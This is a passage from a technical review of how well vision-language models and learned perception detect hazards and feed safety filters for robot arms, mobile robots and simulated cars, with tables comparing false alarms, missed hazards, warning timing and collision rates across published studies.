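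A correct warning is of little use if the robot has no time to react. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) examined the timing of warnings on 34,912 frames from 25 recordings of real robots indoors and in outdoor crowds. It tested three open models of similar size, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision. Each model saw between 2 and 32 recent images, with or without data on the robot's motion and its distance to obstacles, and labelled the current frame safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe.

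Only 4% of the frames were unsafe. A model that called every frame safe would have scored 71.6% accuracy, and the best of the 96 set-ups scored 73.4%. No set-up recognised more than 15 of the 1,419 unsafe frames (1.06%).

That figure may overstate how often the models missed a hazard. It counts an unsafe frame labelled "potentially unsafe" as an error, though that label would still have been a warning. The correct labels also depended mostly on distance, with the limit for "unsafe" at 0.35, 0.5 or 0.6 m depending on the dataset. The prompt omitted these limits to avoid revealing the labelling rule, so a model could detect a nearby person and still mislabel the frame because it applied a different limit.

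For the timing analysis, Farooq and colleagues treated each "potentially unsafe" label as a warning and compared it with the start of the next unsafe event. The minimum useful lead time is

T_required = T_reaction + v/a + T_margin,

where v is the robot's speed, a is its braking deceleration, and the other terms are an assumed reaction time and a safety margin. A warning with less lead time is too late. One that comes more than a set interval before the minimum is too early. Suppose, for example, that a robot moves at 1 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s², and needs half a second each for reaction and margin. It needs 2 s of warning, and with an interval of 5 s, any warning between 2 and 7 s ahead is usable.

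There were 86 unsafe events. With the 5 s interval, four of the set-ups gave these results:

| Set-up | Frame accuracy | Usable | Too early | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32 images and sensor data | 72.8% | 14 | 42 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen, 6 images and sensor data | 70.3% | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |
| InternVL, 2 images | 66.1% | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 images | 54.3% | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |

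The best classifier in this table missed the most events and the worst missed the fewest. Late and missed warnings are the errors that can lead to harm. Qwen with 32 images gave a late warning or none in 30 of the 86 events, compared with only 17 for InternVL with six images.

This doesn't make InternVL the better monitor, because the event count leaves out warnings given when nothing happened. A model that warned constantly would miss no events. Given six images, InternVL mislabelled almost half of all frames, and a robot that slowed down at each warning might make little progress.

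Warnings that came too early were the most common outcome in every set-up the researchers timed. A robot that stops for an early warning loses time. If the software instead uses the warning to draw a keep-out region around a fixed obstacle, the early timing does no harm as long as the region is in the right place, but a region around a moving person would go out of date.

### Harmless scenes that look dangerous

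In *Better Safe Than Sorry?* (2025), Choi, Lee and Song found that almost all the errors were false alarms. They generated 100 pairs of similar-looking images, one showing a real emergency and the other a harmless scene, and asked 17 VLMs whether each situation appeared dangerous or safe. In one pair, the first image shows a person who needs resuscitation and the second shows people practising on a mannequin.

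The models caught 70% to 100% of the emergencies but also called 31% to 96% of the safe scenes dangerous. Qwen2.5-VL-3B caught every emergency but flagged about 96 of the 100 safe scenes. InternVL3-8B had the fewest false alarms, at about 31, but missed 20 emergencies. GPT-4o missed two emergencies, and its precision implies about 54 false alarms, although the paper's text gives a rate of 38%. All 17 models misjudged the same seven safe scenes.

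Four of the models also answered questions about 25 pairs of real photographs. The pattern was similar, with recall between 88% and 100% and precision between 57% and 68%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may differ for newer models.

Choi and colleagues report that in 88% to 98% of the errors, the model identified what was in the picture but exaggerated the danger, so few of the errors came from failing to recognise objects.

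Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, tested this explanation more directly with 355 pairs of construction scenes that differed only in whether a worker stood near an excavator or far from it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B called 74% of the far scenes hazardous, and InternVL3.5-8B called all of them hazardous. Yet Zhou could read the worker's position from both models' internal activations fairly well, and in most pairs each model gave the near scene a higher hazard score than the far one.

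Zhou describes the score as

S = b + Δ·r + ε,

where r is 1 if the worker is near and 0 if far, Δ is the average effect of moving the worker closer, b is the average score of a far scene, and ε is the remaining variation. The model answers "hazard" when S is above zero. Suppose that b = 2 and Δ = 1. A far scene then scores about 2 and a near scene about 3, so the model responds correctly to distance but flags both.

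The high starting score comes largely from a worker and an excavator appearing together. When Zhou removed the worker from the scenes, the share Qwen called hazardous fell to 11%. The worker's presence affected Qwen's score 2.4 times as much as distance did, and InternVL's 3.2 times as much.

Qwen improved most when its final decision used the position information already inside the model. At the same sensitivity, the share of far scenes it correctly classified as safe rose from 36% to 58%. A filter can get a similar benefit by measuring distance separately. If the VLM flags an excavator on the far side of a site, the filter puts a keep-out region around the excavator, which doesn't affect a robot that stays well clear of it.

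Warehouse hazards produce a more mixed picture. *LogiScope-VQA* (2026) gives each model a risk bias score, tanh(log(FNR/FPR)/2), where FNR is the share of hazards missed and FPR the share of safe cases flagged. (The original formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) With natural logarithms this simplifies to

(FNR − FPR)/(FNR + FPR),

which runs from −1, when every error is a false alarm, to +1, when every error is a miss. Most models in that benchmark leaned towards false alarms, though some missed real threats.

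By the same formula, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 scores +0.80 on the arm-contact results and RoboBrain2.0-32B scores −0.63. The score measures only the direction of the errors, so a model that misses 2% of hazards and flags 1% of safe cases gets the same score as one that misses 80% and flags 40%.

### Why the direction changes from test to test

Three of these studies tested Qwen2.5-VL at about the same size, so differences between models can't explain why their results diverge.

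| Test | What the model had to judge | Hazards caught | Safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabbara and colleagues | Is the arm touching or toppling a named object? | 30% | 25% |
| Farooq and colleagues, 32 images, no sensor data | Is the robot's situation safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe? | 0% of unsafe frames | 8% |
| Choi and colleagues | Does the scene appear dangerous? | 88% | about 71% |

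The models tend to miss contact and overreact to scenes that look like familiar emergencies, partly because contact is harder to see. Contact between a gripper and a bottle may take up only a few pixels, and one camera often can't show whether two objects touch or merely overlap in the image. A fire or an injured person is much easier to see, but so is a harmless scene that resembles one.

The false-alarm rate also depends on which safe examples are used. Choi and colleagues designed theirs to look dangerous, whereas the robot recordings contain long stretches in which little happens. A robot in an ordinary corridor would probably have a much lower false-alarm rate than the 71% measured on lookalikes.

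Class balance changes accuracy and precision but not the models' answers, because the models judge each image or clip separately. On the balanced set of arm frames, 92% of Gemini's alarms were correct. If 4% of frames were violations, as in the robot recordings, only a third of its alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

A prompt can shift errors toward either false alarms or misses if it changes the standard for raising an alarm. When Choi and colleagues told four models to answer "dangerous" only for a clear and immediate risk, false alarms fell and misses rose. Rewording a prompt without changing that standard has much less effect. When Wang and colleagues paraphrased their prompt and shuffled the answer letters, GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 3.3 points. Its accuracy on present contact fell by 5.8 points when they asked for the answer alone, without the intermediate distance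 estimates.

*LogiScope-VQA* suggests that developers' safety training may bias models toward false alarms over misses. This may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because many of the same kinds of model mostly missed violations in the arm test.

None of these large tests measures what matters most to a safety filter, whether a model can identify the objects in view that the robot should avoid. A small virtual-reality test in *Autonomous VR-Based Risk Detection for Situational Awareness in Dangerous Settings* (2026) came closer. GPT-4o found 18 of 19 hazards and missed a gas cylinder partly hidden behind another object. It also made four false reports, two of hazards that didn't exist and two that misdescribed a real hazard, such as placing an unsecured cylinder "in a safety zone". Nineteen hazards are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result fits the idea that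 VLMs are better at naming visible hazards than at judging contact or distance.

### What recorded images can't show about motion

Most answers in these tests don't include a location. If a model labels a whole image dangerous, the robot can only slow down or stop, whereas a false alarm about a single object often leaves the robot's route open.

Recorded images also come from runs in which some other controller moved the robot. Tabbara and colleagues collected their frames from an arm with no filter in deliberately crowded scenes, and 88.6% of its runs contained a violation. A working filter would keep the arm out of many of the positions in those frames.

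A robot usually gets several looks at a hazard, which should help if its errors vary from one look to the next. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 three times on the same 120 clips of present contact. Any two runs disagreed on about 11% of the clips, and the majority answer was right on 44.2%, slightly below the 45.3% average for single runs. Repeating the question therefore didn't improve accuracy. New viewpoints might, but this test didn't include them.

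Tabbara and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test, without the eleven VLMs from the image test. They trained a neural network to predict whether an action would lead to a collision with an object named in an instruction. When the network predicted a collision, a filter replaced the action with a similar one that the network rated as safe, if it could find one. One version received exact positions from the simulator, and the other received camera images processed by the vision-language part of a robot policy.

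Each version ran on the same 50 scenes. In Safe Grab the arm had to move a block to a goal, and in Safe Wipe it had to wipe up dirt. The "general" filter used one network for all objects, while the "single" filters used a separate network for each object.

| Filter and input | Safe Grab: collisions | Safe Grab: tasks completed | Safe Wipe: collisions | Safe Wipe: dirt removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
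| No filter | 76% | 100% | 84% | 62% |
| General, exact positions | 46% | 60% | 48% | 9% |
| General, camera | 46% | 40% | 72% | 6% |
| Single, exact positions | 48% | 62% | 18% | 15% |
| Single, camera | 56% | 54% | 58% | 6% |

Even with exact positions, the arm collided in nearly half of the scenes under the general filter, so better perception alone would not have made it safe. When two forbidden objects stood close together, for example, the filter might steer the arm away from one and into the other. At other times the arm jittered in front of an obstacle without finishing the task.

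Replacing exact positions with camera input mostly reduced task completion in Safe Grab and safety in Safe Wipe. In Safe Grab, the robot collided just as often under the general filter, but the filter overrode the controller about twice as often (18% of the time, up from 9%) and the robot completed fewer tasks. In Safe Wipe, the filter intervened less often, and collisions rose from 48% to 72%.

The share of harm that comes from perception also depends on the filter. For the single filters in Safe Wipe, switching from exact positions to cameras raised collisions from 18% to 58%, a much larger increase than for the general filter. Some of that increase may come from how the network compresses images by averaging their features, which can discard spatial detail. The most common cause of poor performance was missing depth information, which made it hard to tell whether the arm was touching an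 object or only passing in front of it.

Another test measured both kinds of error by sending the arm towards a forbidden object in one run and a harmless one in another. In Safe Grab, the camera-based general filter let the arm hit the forbidden object in 26% of runs, and the arm failed to reach the harmless one in another 26%. With objects the filter was not trained on, these rates rose to 52% and 40%, so unfamiliar objects made it less safe and more restrictive.

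The filter's delay did not affect these results because the simulator paused while it ran. The camera-based version of the filter took about 220 ms per step, more than four times the 50 ms available on a real arm at the same control rate.

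## Where failures arise when robots run on model-built constraints

In the closed-loop test by Tabbara and colleagues, the instruction named the object to avoid. Other researchers let a model choose the hazards, or at least locate them, and recorded why runs failed. Ravichandran and colleagues group the causes into context failures, where the VLM supplied the wrong rules; grounding failures, where the rules were right but the software applied them to the wrong place; and enforcement failures, where the filter let the robot enter a correctly drawn off-limits region. Many of the samples are small, and in nearly every case the people who built the system also judged why it failed.

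### What a score of zero violations covers

Brunke and colleagues gave GPT-4o the names of the objects in a scene and asked which spatial relations would be unsafe for the object in the gripper. They checked its answers against more than 50 correct constraints. When one prompt asked for all the constraints at once, recall was 78% and precision 29%. When each prompt asked about a single object and relation, recall rose to 99% and precision to 60%. At those rates, for every 100 correct constraints, GPT-4o would miss 1 instead of 22 and add about 66 unnecessary constraints instead of 191.

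Both kinds of error fell, which could not result from changing only the model's threshold for raising an alarm. Two in five constraints were still unnecessary. The researchers adjusted the final prompt until it was accurate enough on their validation set, so recall may be lower on unfamiliar scenes.

People then steered a real arm through three static tabletop scenes with different objects in the gripper, for 40 trajectories per method. Without a filter, the arm broke at least one constraint in 11% to 70% of time steps, depending on the scene and the object. With the full filter, it did so in 0% of time steps for every scene and object.

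That zero counts only violations of constraints the system generated itself. If GPT-4o had left out the laptop, a cup passing over the keyboard would have counted as safe. In one scene, with balloons and a paper towel on the table and a cup of water in the gripper, a filter that ignored semantic constraints also scored 0%. Either the model generated no rule about water there or the operators never broke the rule it generated, and the score would be 0% in both cases.

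The result is therefore evidence about enforcement, because the filter kept the gripper out of the regions the software had drawn. Even so, 40 trajectories without a violation are compatible with a true enforcement failure rate of up to about 7% per trajectory. The rule against tilting the cup is weaker than the others, because the filter treats it as a penalty and may break it. The gripper's median turning speed was 75% lower with the cup than with a dry sponge, which makes a spill less likely but doesn't rule it out.

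The unnecessary constraints did not slow people down in the one task the researchers timed. Operators moved a bottle 132 times an hour with the filter and 120 times without it, and they spent none of the time breaking constraints with the filter, compared with 5% without it. A single bottle task is weak evidence of how an arm would perform in a crowded kitchen, where unnecessarily restricted regions are more likely to overlap the only route.

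### Hazards that the model recognised too late

Testing the rules themselves requires someone other than the model to decide what is hazardous. Ravichandran and colleagues did this with 12 tasks in a simulated warehouse, hospital and outdoor area, each repeated five times from random starting points. In six tasks, the nominal controller headed straight for a hazard, such as a wet floor, the area behind a row of cones, or the space within a metre of a working forklift. In the other six, its route was safe, though sometimes narrow. The table shows their percentages as numbers of runs.

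| Source of the rules | Hazards avoided (of 30 runs) | Safe tasks completed (of 30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers, who supplied correct rules | 29 | 30 |
| The VLM, from camera images | 28 | 29 |
| A language model, before the run began | 5 | 28 |
| None (obstacle avoidance only) | 0 | 30 |

The VLM-based system succeeded in 57 of 60 runs (95.0%). The researchers attribute two of the three failures to context (3.3% of runs) and one to grounding (1.7%). In both context failures, the VLM failed to identify the hazard in the images that mattered and gave the correct rules only for later images, after the robot had already behaved unsafely.

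The wet floor sign from the earlier example shows how hard such a miss is to correct. The VLM's written explanation was that there were no hazards, and it marked the whole floor as safe. The map compares counts of safe and unsafe depth points, so this answer added safe points in the wet area that later correct answers had to outnumber with unsafe ones. At 0.35 m/s, the speed used in the safety calculation, the robot travels about 1.5 m between answers. The software also ignores depth readings from the sign once the robot is within 3 m of it. In the other four repeats of the task, the VLM supplied the right constraint.

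The researchers placed the goals adversarially, so that the unfiltered robot would enter the hazard every time. A robot doing ordinary work would head for a hazard less often, so 2 failures in 30 runs is not an estimate of how often it would enter one. Ravichandran and colleagues treat the 93% success rate on unsafe tasks as support for their theorem's 90% figure, but 28 successes in 30 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 78% to 99%, and the runs cover only six hazards.

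Rules written before the run performed far worse. These generic rules worked only in obvious cases, such as prominent hazard signs, and they also blocked two safe runs.

Answering faster could reduce late recognition, but it can also make the answers less accurate. When the researchers removed the step in which the VLM reasons in writing, the average answer time on 100 test images fell from 4.1 to 2.8 seconds. Accuracy fell from 85% to 77% on unsafe regions and from 91% to 61% on safe ones. A robot using the quicker version would get its constraints earlier, but it would probably treat much more free floor as off-limits.

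### The right rule in the wrong place

The remaining simulated failure of the VLM-based system came from ghost obstacles. Noise in the depth readings put points into the map where nothing stood, and these blocked the robot on a safe task. Grounding errors can do more than delay a robot, though. The robot with perfect rules also failed once, on an unsafe task, and the researchers traced that failure to grounding too.

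Grounding caused more trouble on a real robot. Ravichandran and colleagues ran the system on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. It succeeded in 26 of 30 runs (86.6%), with two failures on safe tasks and two on unsafe ones. In one run, the VLM's rules were too strict and blocked a safe route. The researchers attribute the other three failures to misplaced constraints and misdetected objects. If that is right, both failures to avoid a hazard came from grounding, whereas in simulation they came from the VLM. (The published shares, 3.9% for context and 9.0% for grounding, don't correspond to whole runs out of 30. One and three runs are the nearest fit.)

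Spot's depth camera gives sparse and noisy readings, so the researchers had another model estimate depth from the colour image, then rescaled the estimate to match the camera's readings. An error in that scale would make all the hazards in the image appear too near or too far.

*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison of grounding methods because a person supplies the rule. An operator types an instruction such as "avoid rugs", a language model turns it into a structured constraint, and vision models find the object. The safety filter simulates many possible motions a short way ahead, rather than using a CBF, and overrides the controller if the controller's planned motion would come too close to breaking a rule.

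The researchers compared their system with Safe-Lang, which comes from *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024). They replaced Safe-Lang's original filter with their own, so the two systems differed mainly in perception. Each run lasted at most 35 seconds in a simulator with noise-free sensors. When a robot ran out of time, they recorded whether an oversized keep-out region had blocked the route or the filter had kept intervening even though a route was open.

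| Type of rule | System | Rule respected | Blocked by perception | Blocked by filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep out of an area (20 runs each) | Feng and colleagues | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| | Safe-Lang | 70% | 45% | 0% |
| | Obstacle avoidance only | 25% | n/a | 10% |
| Don't go beneath an object (25 runs each) | Feng and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 8% |
| | Safe-Lang | 96% | 16% | 0% |
| | Obstacle avoidance only | 80% | 0% | 28% |

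On rules about areas, Safe-Lang was less safe and also got stuck more often. Its masks tended to be too large, and in one scene the mask for a tree also covered the passages beside it. Feng and colleagues don't explain the six runs in which Safe-Lang broke the rule. A vision model may draw one object too large and overlook another, so an average tendency to over-mark doesn't guarantee that it will mark any particular hazard.

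Safe-Lang did better on the "beneath" rules, partly by accident. It projects the box around the named object down to the floor, which covers roughly the forbidden area under a table or tree, plus some space that should have stayed open. These tasks were also a weaker test, since plain obstacle avoidance satisfied the rule in 80% of runs.

The researchers did only five runs per instruction, and they chose both the scenes and the changes to the rival system. Their one comparison on a real robot used a single instruction, "Don't go under the standing desk", in a cluttered office. The robot with only obstacle avoidance went under the desk, Safe-Lang ran out of time, and the new system reached the goal despite reflective monitors and a drifting position estimate.

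### Parts of the robot that the constraints leave out

Robot arms have a further source of collisions even when the model identifies every hazard correctly. Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 1,600 episodes across 16 tabletop tasks, with an obstacle either near the target or in the arm's path. The nominal controller is π0.5, a learned policy that turns images and an instruction directly into arm motions. In their own tests, adding their filter to this controller cut the share of episodes with a collision from 82.9% to 31.1% when the gripper could both move and turn.

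They attribute the remaining collisions to misidentified obstacles, inaccurate grounding, clean-up steps that shrank the obstacle, and parts of the arm that the filter doesn't protect. They don't report how many collisions each cause produced, but two later studies help separate the causes.

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, reran the same filter with the correct obstacle label in place of the VLM's answer, and it still collided in 27.0% of episodes. Some of the drop from 31.1% may be because they also ran the controllers faster and changed how they detected collisions. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, gave a similar filter the obstacle's true outline at the start of each episode. It collided in an average of 20.8% of episodes across the tasks with fixed obstacles.

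Wilkinson and colleagues' own filter builds a map of occupied space from depth readings and computes a function h that is zero at every obstacle's surface and positive in free space, so it doesn't need a model to pick out the most dangerous object. It then applies the CBF condition at sample points all over the arm and, once the gripper closes, over the object it holds.

| Filter | What it knows about obstacles | Episodes with a collision |
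|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, original test | One obstacle, named by the VLM | 31.1% |
| Same filter, re-tested by Wilkinson and colleagues | One obstacle, with the correct label | 27.0% |
| Park and colleagues, fixed constraint | One obstacle, with its true outline | 20.8% |
| Park and colleagues, updated constraints | All movable objects, tracked by camera | 27.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, arm only | A depth map of the scene | 23.3% |
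| Wilkinson and colleagues, arm and held object | A depth map of the scene | 8.8% |

Without any filter, the arm collided in 77% to 83% of episodes across the three studies. It still collided in 21% to 27% of episodes when the filters had correct information about the obstacle. Also protecting the object in the gripper removed more than half of the collisions that remained with the whole-arm filter. The studies count collisions differently, so small differences between rows mean little.

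This suggests that incomplete models of the robot cause more of the remaining collisions on this benchmark than misnamed hazards do. Even with a better VLM, a bowl in the gripper may strike a milk carton while the gripper stays outside the carton's keep-out region.

The 8.8% depends partly on how Wilkinson and colleagues define a collision. The simulator sometimes records contact between objects that are visibly apart, and they exclude those cases. This removes 59% of the contacts recorded with their filter but only 11% of those recorded without one. Under the original criterion, which counts any obstacle that moves by more than a millimetre, their filter still had the highest avoidance rate. They attribute its remaining collisions to obstacles that the cameras did not capture, objects that slipped in the grip, and the simulator's contact errors.

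### Constraints that go out of date

Hu and colleagues' benchmark has only static obstacles. Park and colleagues added an obstacle that moves across the scene in 1.5 seconds and then stops. They chose a speed slow enough for a competent filter to handle, but fast enough that the filter needs updated positions at every control step. Earlier filters typically query the VLM only once, at the start, because queries are slow.

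Park and colleagues copied that design using the obstacle's true outline, so the constraint was exact at the start but wrong as soon as the obstacle moved. Averaged over four groups of tasks, the robot collided in 70.8% of episodes with this filter, compared with 76.3% without a filter. In two of the four groups, the filter did not reduce collisions.

Their own system, which updates the position of every object 20 times a second, collided in 26.9%, close to its 27.4% with static obstacles. The comparison isolates the effect of stale constraints better than any other here, because the old constraint's only error was being out of date. It also shows a drawback of continuous perception. With static obstacles, the updating system collided somewhat more often than the one using a fixed constraint with the true outline (27.4% against 20.8%), and nearly three times as often on one group of long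 tasks (39.5% against 14.0%).

Another option is to keep the VLM out of the part of the system that prevents collisions. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) takes obstacle positions from geometry and uses the VLM only to adjust how cautiously the filter approaches them. The system reads the probabilities of the model's possible answers instead of waiting for a written one, which cuts the average delay to 0.158 s. At 0.5 m/s, a robot travels 8 cm in that time, compared with about 2 m during the delay of the VLM that Ravichandran and colleagues use. With the same obstacle geometry, the robot left 0.405 m more room around a person than around a harmless object.

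In such a design, a VLM that mistakes a person for a box would make the robot pass too close, but the geometric constraint would still be there to prevent contact. The design is faster, but the VLM only adjusts caution around things already in the robot's geometric model, so it can't close off a wet floor, which has no shape of its own.

Even a fast answer describes the past, and a filter can allow for this by widening its margin as the answer ages. Suppose, as an invented example, that a robot keeps 0.1 m from a box and 0.5 m from a person, and that the VLM has just reported that nobody is present. If the filter trusts the latest answer, the margin stays at 0.1 m until the next one, even if someone reaches in. If it always assumes a person, the margin stays at 0.5 m and may close the only route. A margin that depends on age falls between the two:

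m(τ) = 0.1 + 0.4·p(τ), with p(τ) = 0.5·(1 − e^(−τ/2)).

Here τ is the age of the answer in seconds, and p is the filter's working estimate of the chance that a person has since appeared. The margin is 0.1 m for a fresh answer, 0.18 m after one second and 0.27 m after four, and it never exceeds 0.3 m without new evidence.

To err on the safe side, the rule must measure an answer's age from when the camera takes the picture, not from when the answer arrives. Otherwise, the margin is too small by the amount it would have grown during the VLM's delay. The rule also needs an exception after an answer that a person is present. Without it, p would drift back to its average value of 0.5, and the margin would shrink from 0.5 m to 0.3 m although nobody had confirmed that the person had left.

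The drawback of an ageing margin is that the growing region can eventually enclose a stationary robot. The filter would then push the robot away, as it does when a false alarm appears on top of it.

### Objects that the robot has to touch

A mobile robot can treat every hazard as something to avoid, but an arm has to touch the object it is picking up. The filter therefore has to exempt that object, and perception has to identify it. Exempting the wrong object is unsafe because the filter no longer protects that object, while exempting nothing is over-cautious because the arm can't grasp its target.

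Park and colleagues use the policy itself to choose which object to exempt. They found a component of π0.5's network whose attention (the weight it gives each part of the image) falls mostly on the object the arm is about to handle. The system exempts the object with the most attention relative to its size over recent frames. If no object has a clear lead, it exempts none, which favours safety over completing the task.

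On their real arm, Wilkinson and colleagues use an object detector to find the items the arm will pick up or place things on, then clear those areas from the map of occupied space. A misplaced detection box would open a hole in the keep-out region. If depth noise marks the space around the arm's own body as occupied, the filter may try to steer the arm away from itself or find no permitted command. To prevent this, they discard readings close to the arm, with an extra 2 cm for movement and calibration errors.

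Some of the actions a filter blocks are ones the robot should not take. In tasks where the target object varied, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter reduced task completion from 49.5% to 39.0%, but some of the failures occurred because the filter stopped the policy from reaching for the wrong object. Completion without a collision rose from 20.8% to 38.2% in the same tasks, so the fall in raw completion overstates how much the filter hurt performance.

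Filters may also help robots complete more tasks. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the filter raised task completion from 57.8% to 67.5%, because the unfiltered arm often knocked things over and then could not finish. On the longest tasks, though, completion fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Some tasks failed because the filter pushed the arm into positions that were not in the policy's training data, and the policy then behaved erratically. The robot can fail to recover even when the constraint is correct.

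### Comparing the causes

Ravichandran et al. and Feng et al. report their failures in enough detail to convert them into counts. The Feng et al. figures cover all 22 instructions, including rules about speed.

| Test | Runs | Failed to avoid a hazard or broke a rule | Blocked or out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravichandran and colleagues, simulation | 60 | 2, both from hazards named too late | 1, from a ghost obstacle |
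| Ravichandran and colleagues, real robot | 30 | 2, both from grounding | 2, one from an over-strict VLM rule and one from grounding |
| Feng and colleagues, simulation | 110 | 3, no cause given | 14, half from perception and half from the filter |

Work was blocked in 17 runs and behaviour was unsafe in 7, although the ratio depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The robot arms showed the reverse pattern, colliding in 9% to 31% of episodes with a filter in place. An arm works within centimetres of the objects it must not hit, so a small error in its geometry can cause contact, while a mobile robot usually has more room.

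In the tests by Feng and colleagues, better perception could have prevented at most half of the blocked runs. In the other half, the filter kept overriding the controller although the route was open. Their language model turned 52 of 60 typed instructions into correct constraints and failed harmlessly on the other eight by asking for clarification. A VLM that reads hazards from a picture while the robot is moving usually has nobody to ask for clarification.

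Ravichandran and colleagues recorded no enforcement failures, and Brunke and colleagues saw none against their own constraints. But control can still have problems once perception is right. Tabbara and colleagues report that many failures in a block-stacking task came after their filter had guided the arm to the correct block.

Grounding errors include hazards that the software misplaced, for example by half a metre, and hazards that the VLM named correctly but the second vision model failed to find. The difference matters for safety because a wider margin helps only with misplaced hazards. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the failures on their real robot to both kinds of error but don't count them separately, so their results don't show how many a wider margin would have prevented.

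## Experiments that inject or isolate perception errors

Failure counts depend on someone judging, after a failed run, which part of the system was to blame. An experiment can avoid that judgement by keeping the controller and the scene the same, changing only what the controller perceives, and comparing the outcomes. If the vehicle is safe with correct information and unsafe with one particular error, that error caused the harm, at least in that scene and with that controller. Park and colleagues' frozen constraint, described above, was a small experiment of this kind.

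Most of these experiments use simulated cars, and none uses a VLM to name hazards. The errors come from ordinary object detectors, or researchers insert them directly into the list of objects that the controller receives. Nearly all the tests are closed-loop, so re-planning can compensate for an error, as *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. The tests can therefore reveal when an error doesn't matter.

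### The same controllers with true and learned perception

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) simulated a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from a car ahead. They combined three road shapes, six weather settings and three steering controllers to make 54 scenarios. The controller received either the true distance, lane position and heading from the simulator or estimates of them from two vision networks and a depth camera.

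With true observations, all 54 scenarios were safe. With learned perception, only 9 were safe, all in clear weather, and the other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The controllers were therefore good enough, and perception accounts for every failure. This failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary driving, because the researchers chose five of the weather settings for being extreme. Errors in distance, lane position and heading also occurred together, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

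As a correction, the researchers then added another network, trained on about 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states. It takes each estimate and returns a set of true states that could have produced it, and the software passes the riskiest one to the controller. To take an invented example, if an estimate of 20 m in fog has come from true distances between 14 and 22 m, the controller brakes as if the car ahead were 14 m away. This is the same idea as the measurement-robust filters, except that the allowance for error comes from data and changes with each estimate.

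The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and left the nine safe ones safe. The recovered runs took on average 2.8% longer than runs with true observations, so the added caution caused little delay on a road with one car ahead.

In the other 12 scenarios, the true state was outside the set, according to the logs. The guarantee holds only if the set always contains the true state, but on held-out data it did so only 91.2% of the time. Choosing the riskiest member of the set doesn't help if the real situation is worse than every member. The correction can handle the kinds of errors it was trained on, but like any other filter, it can miss other kinds.

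The results suggest that an average rate is a poor guide to which runs fail. Of the 15 runs with each steering controller, 9, 3 and 0 failed, although the perception and the correction were identical. Each controller takes the car through slightly different positions, which may be enough to change which images the networks get wrong. At a rate of 8.8%, a run with 100 estimates would contain about nine states outside the set, yet most runs ended safely, so either many of those states were harmless or they came in clusters.

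### Injecting one error at a time

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, tested the types of error separately. Their simulated car had an emergency brake that acted when the estimated time to collision fell below 1.2 s, and a cruise controller that kept a gap to the car ahead. They altered the object list that both controllers received.

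| Injected error | Traffic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead vanishes for over 0.4 s | Highway | Collisions in 27.3% of runs, braking 0.6 s late on average |
| Phantom obstacle | Highway | Emergency braking in 41.8% of runs, no collisions with the phantom |
| Distance read 20% too long | Highway | Braking 0.5 s late, under 1 s to collision in 18.7% of runs |
| Distance read too short | Stop-and-go | 46.2% more emergency braking, average speed 8.1% lower |
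| Object flickers in and out | All | Braking that switched on and off in 52.4% of runs |

The pattern matches the predictions of the control mathematics. Missing an object or placing it too far away delays braking, while detecting an object that isn't there or placing a real one too close causes unnecessary braking.

The exact percentages may be inaccurate. The emergency brake acted in 6.1% of the error-free runs, even though the smallest time to collision reported for those runs was 1.6 s, above the brake's 1.2 s threshold. The comparison between error types is probably more reliable than any single figure.

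The gap lasted under half a second, but the researchers attribute the many collisions to how the controller handled the car ahead when it reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and restarted its hazard estimate, which delayed braking further. A controller that remembered the car would have lost less time.

Phantoms could be even briefer, lasting less than 0.3 s in 72.6% of the runs where one triggered the emergency brake. In 38.7% of the affected runs, the headway fell below 1.2 s just after the false braking. Whether that ends in a crash depends on the traffic. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which relates perception errors to failures of the whole vehicle, gives the example of a following car that is too close to react to an unexpected stop. It also gives the opposite case, in which missing the car ahead has no consequences because that car is faster.

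*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment, found that phantom objects can lead to collisions. It simulated 18,356 crossings of an intersection without traffic lights, about half of them with one of six injected errors. Missed objects, blind regions, angular drift, phantoms and delay all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift brought vehicles closer together but didn't significantly raise the odds. Phantoms probably raised them because a car that brakes for nothing in the middle of an intersection stays in the path of crossing traffic, so false alarms are merely over-cautious only where it is safe to stand still.

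Ganiuly and colleagues also tested two remedies that don't change the perception system. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking cut false emergency braking by 63.7%. Slowing down whenever detections became unstable cut collisions from 27.3% to 9.4% in highway tests where a car vanished from the detections, and it increased travel time by 6.8%. Both remedies use detections from earlier frames, unlike a controller that uses only the latest frame.

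### Why the length of an error can matter more than its frequency

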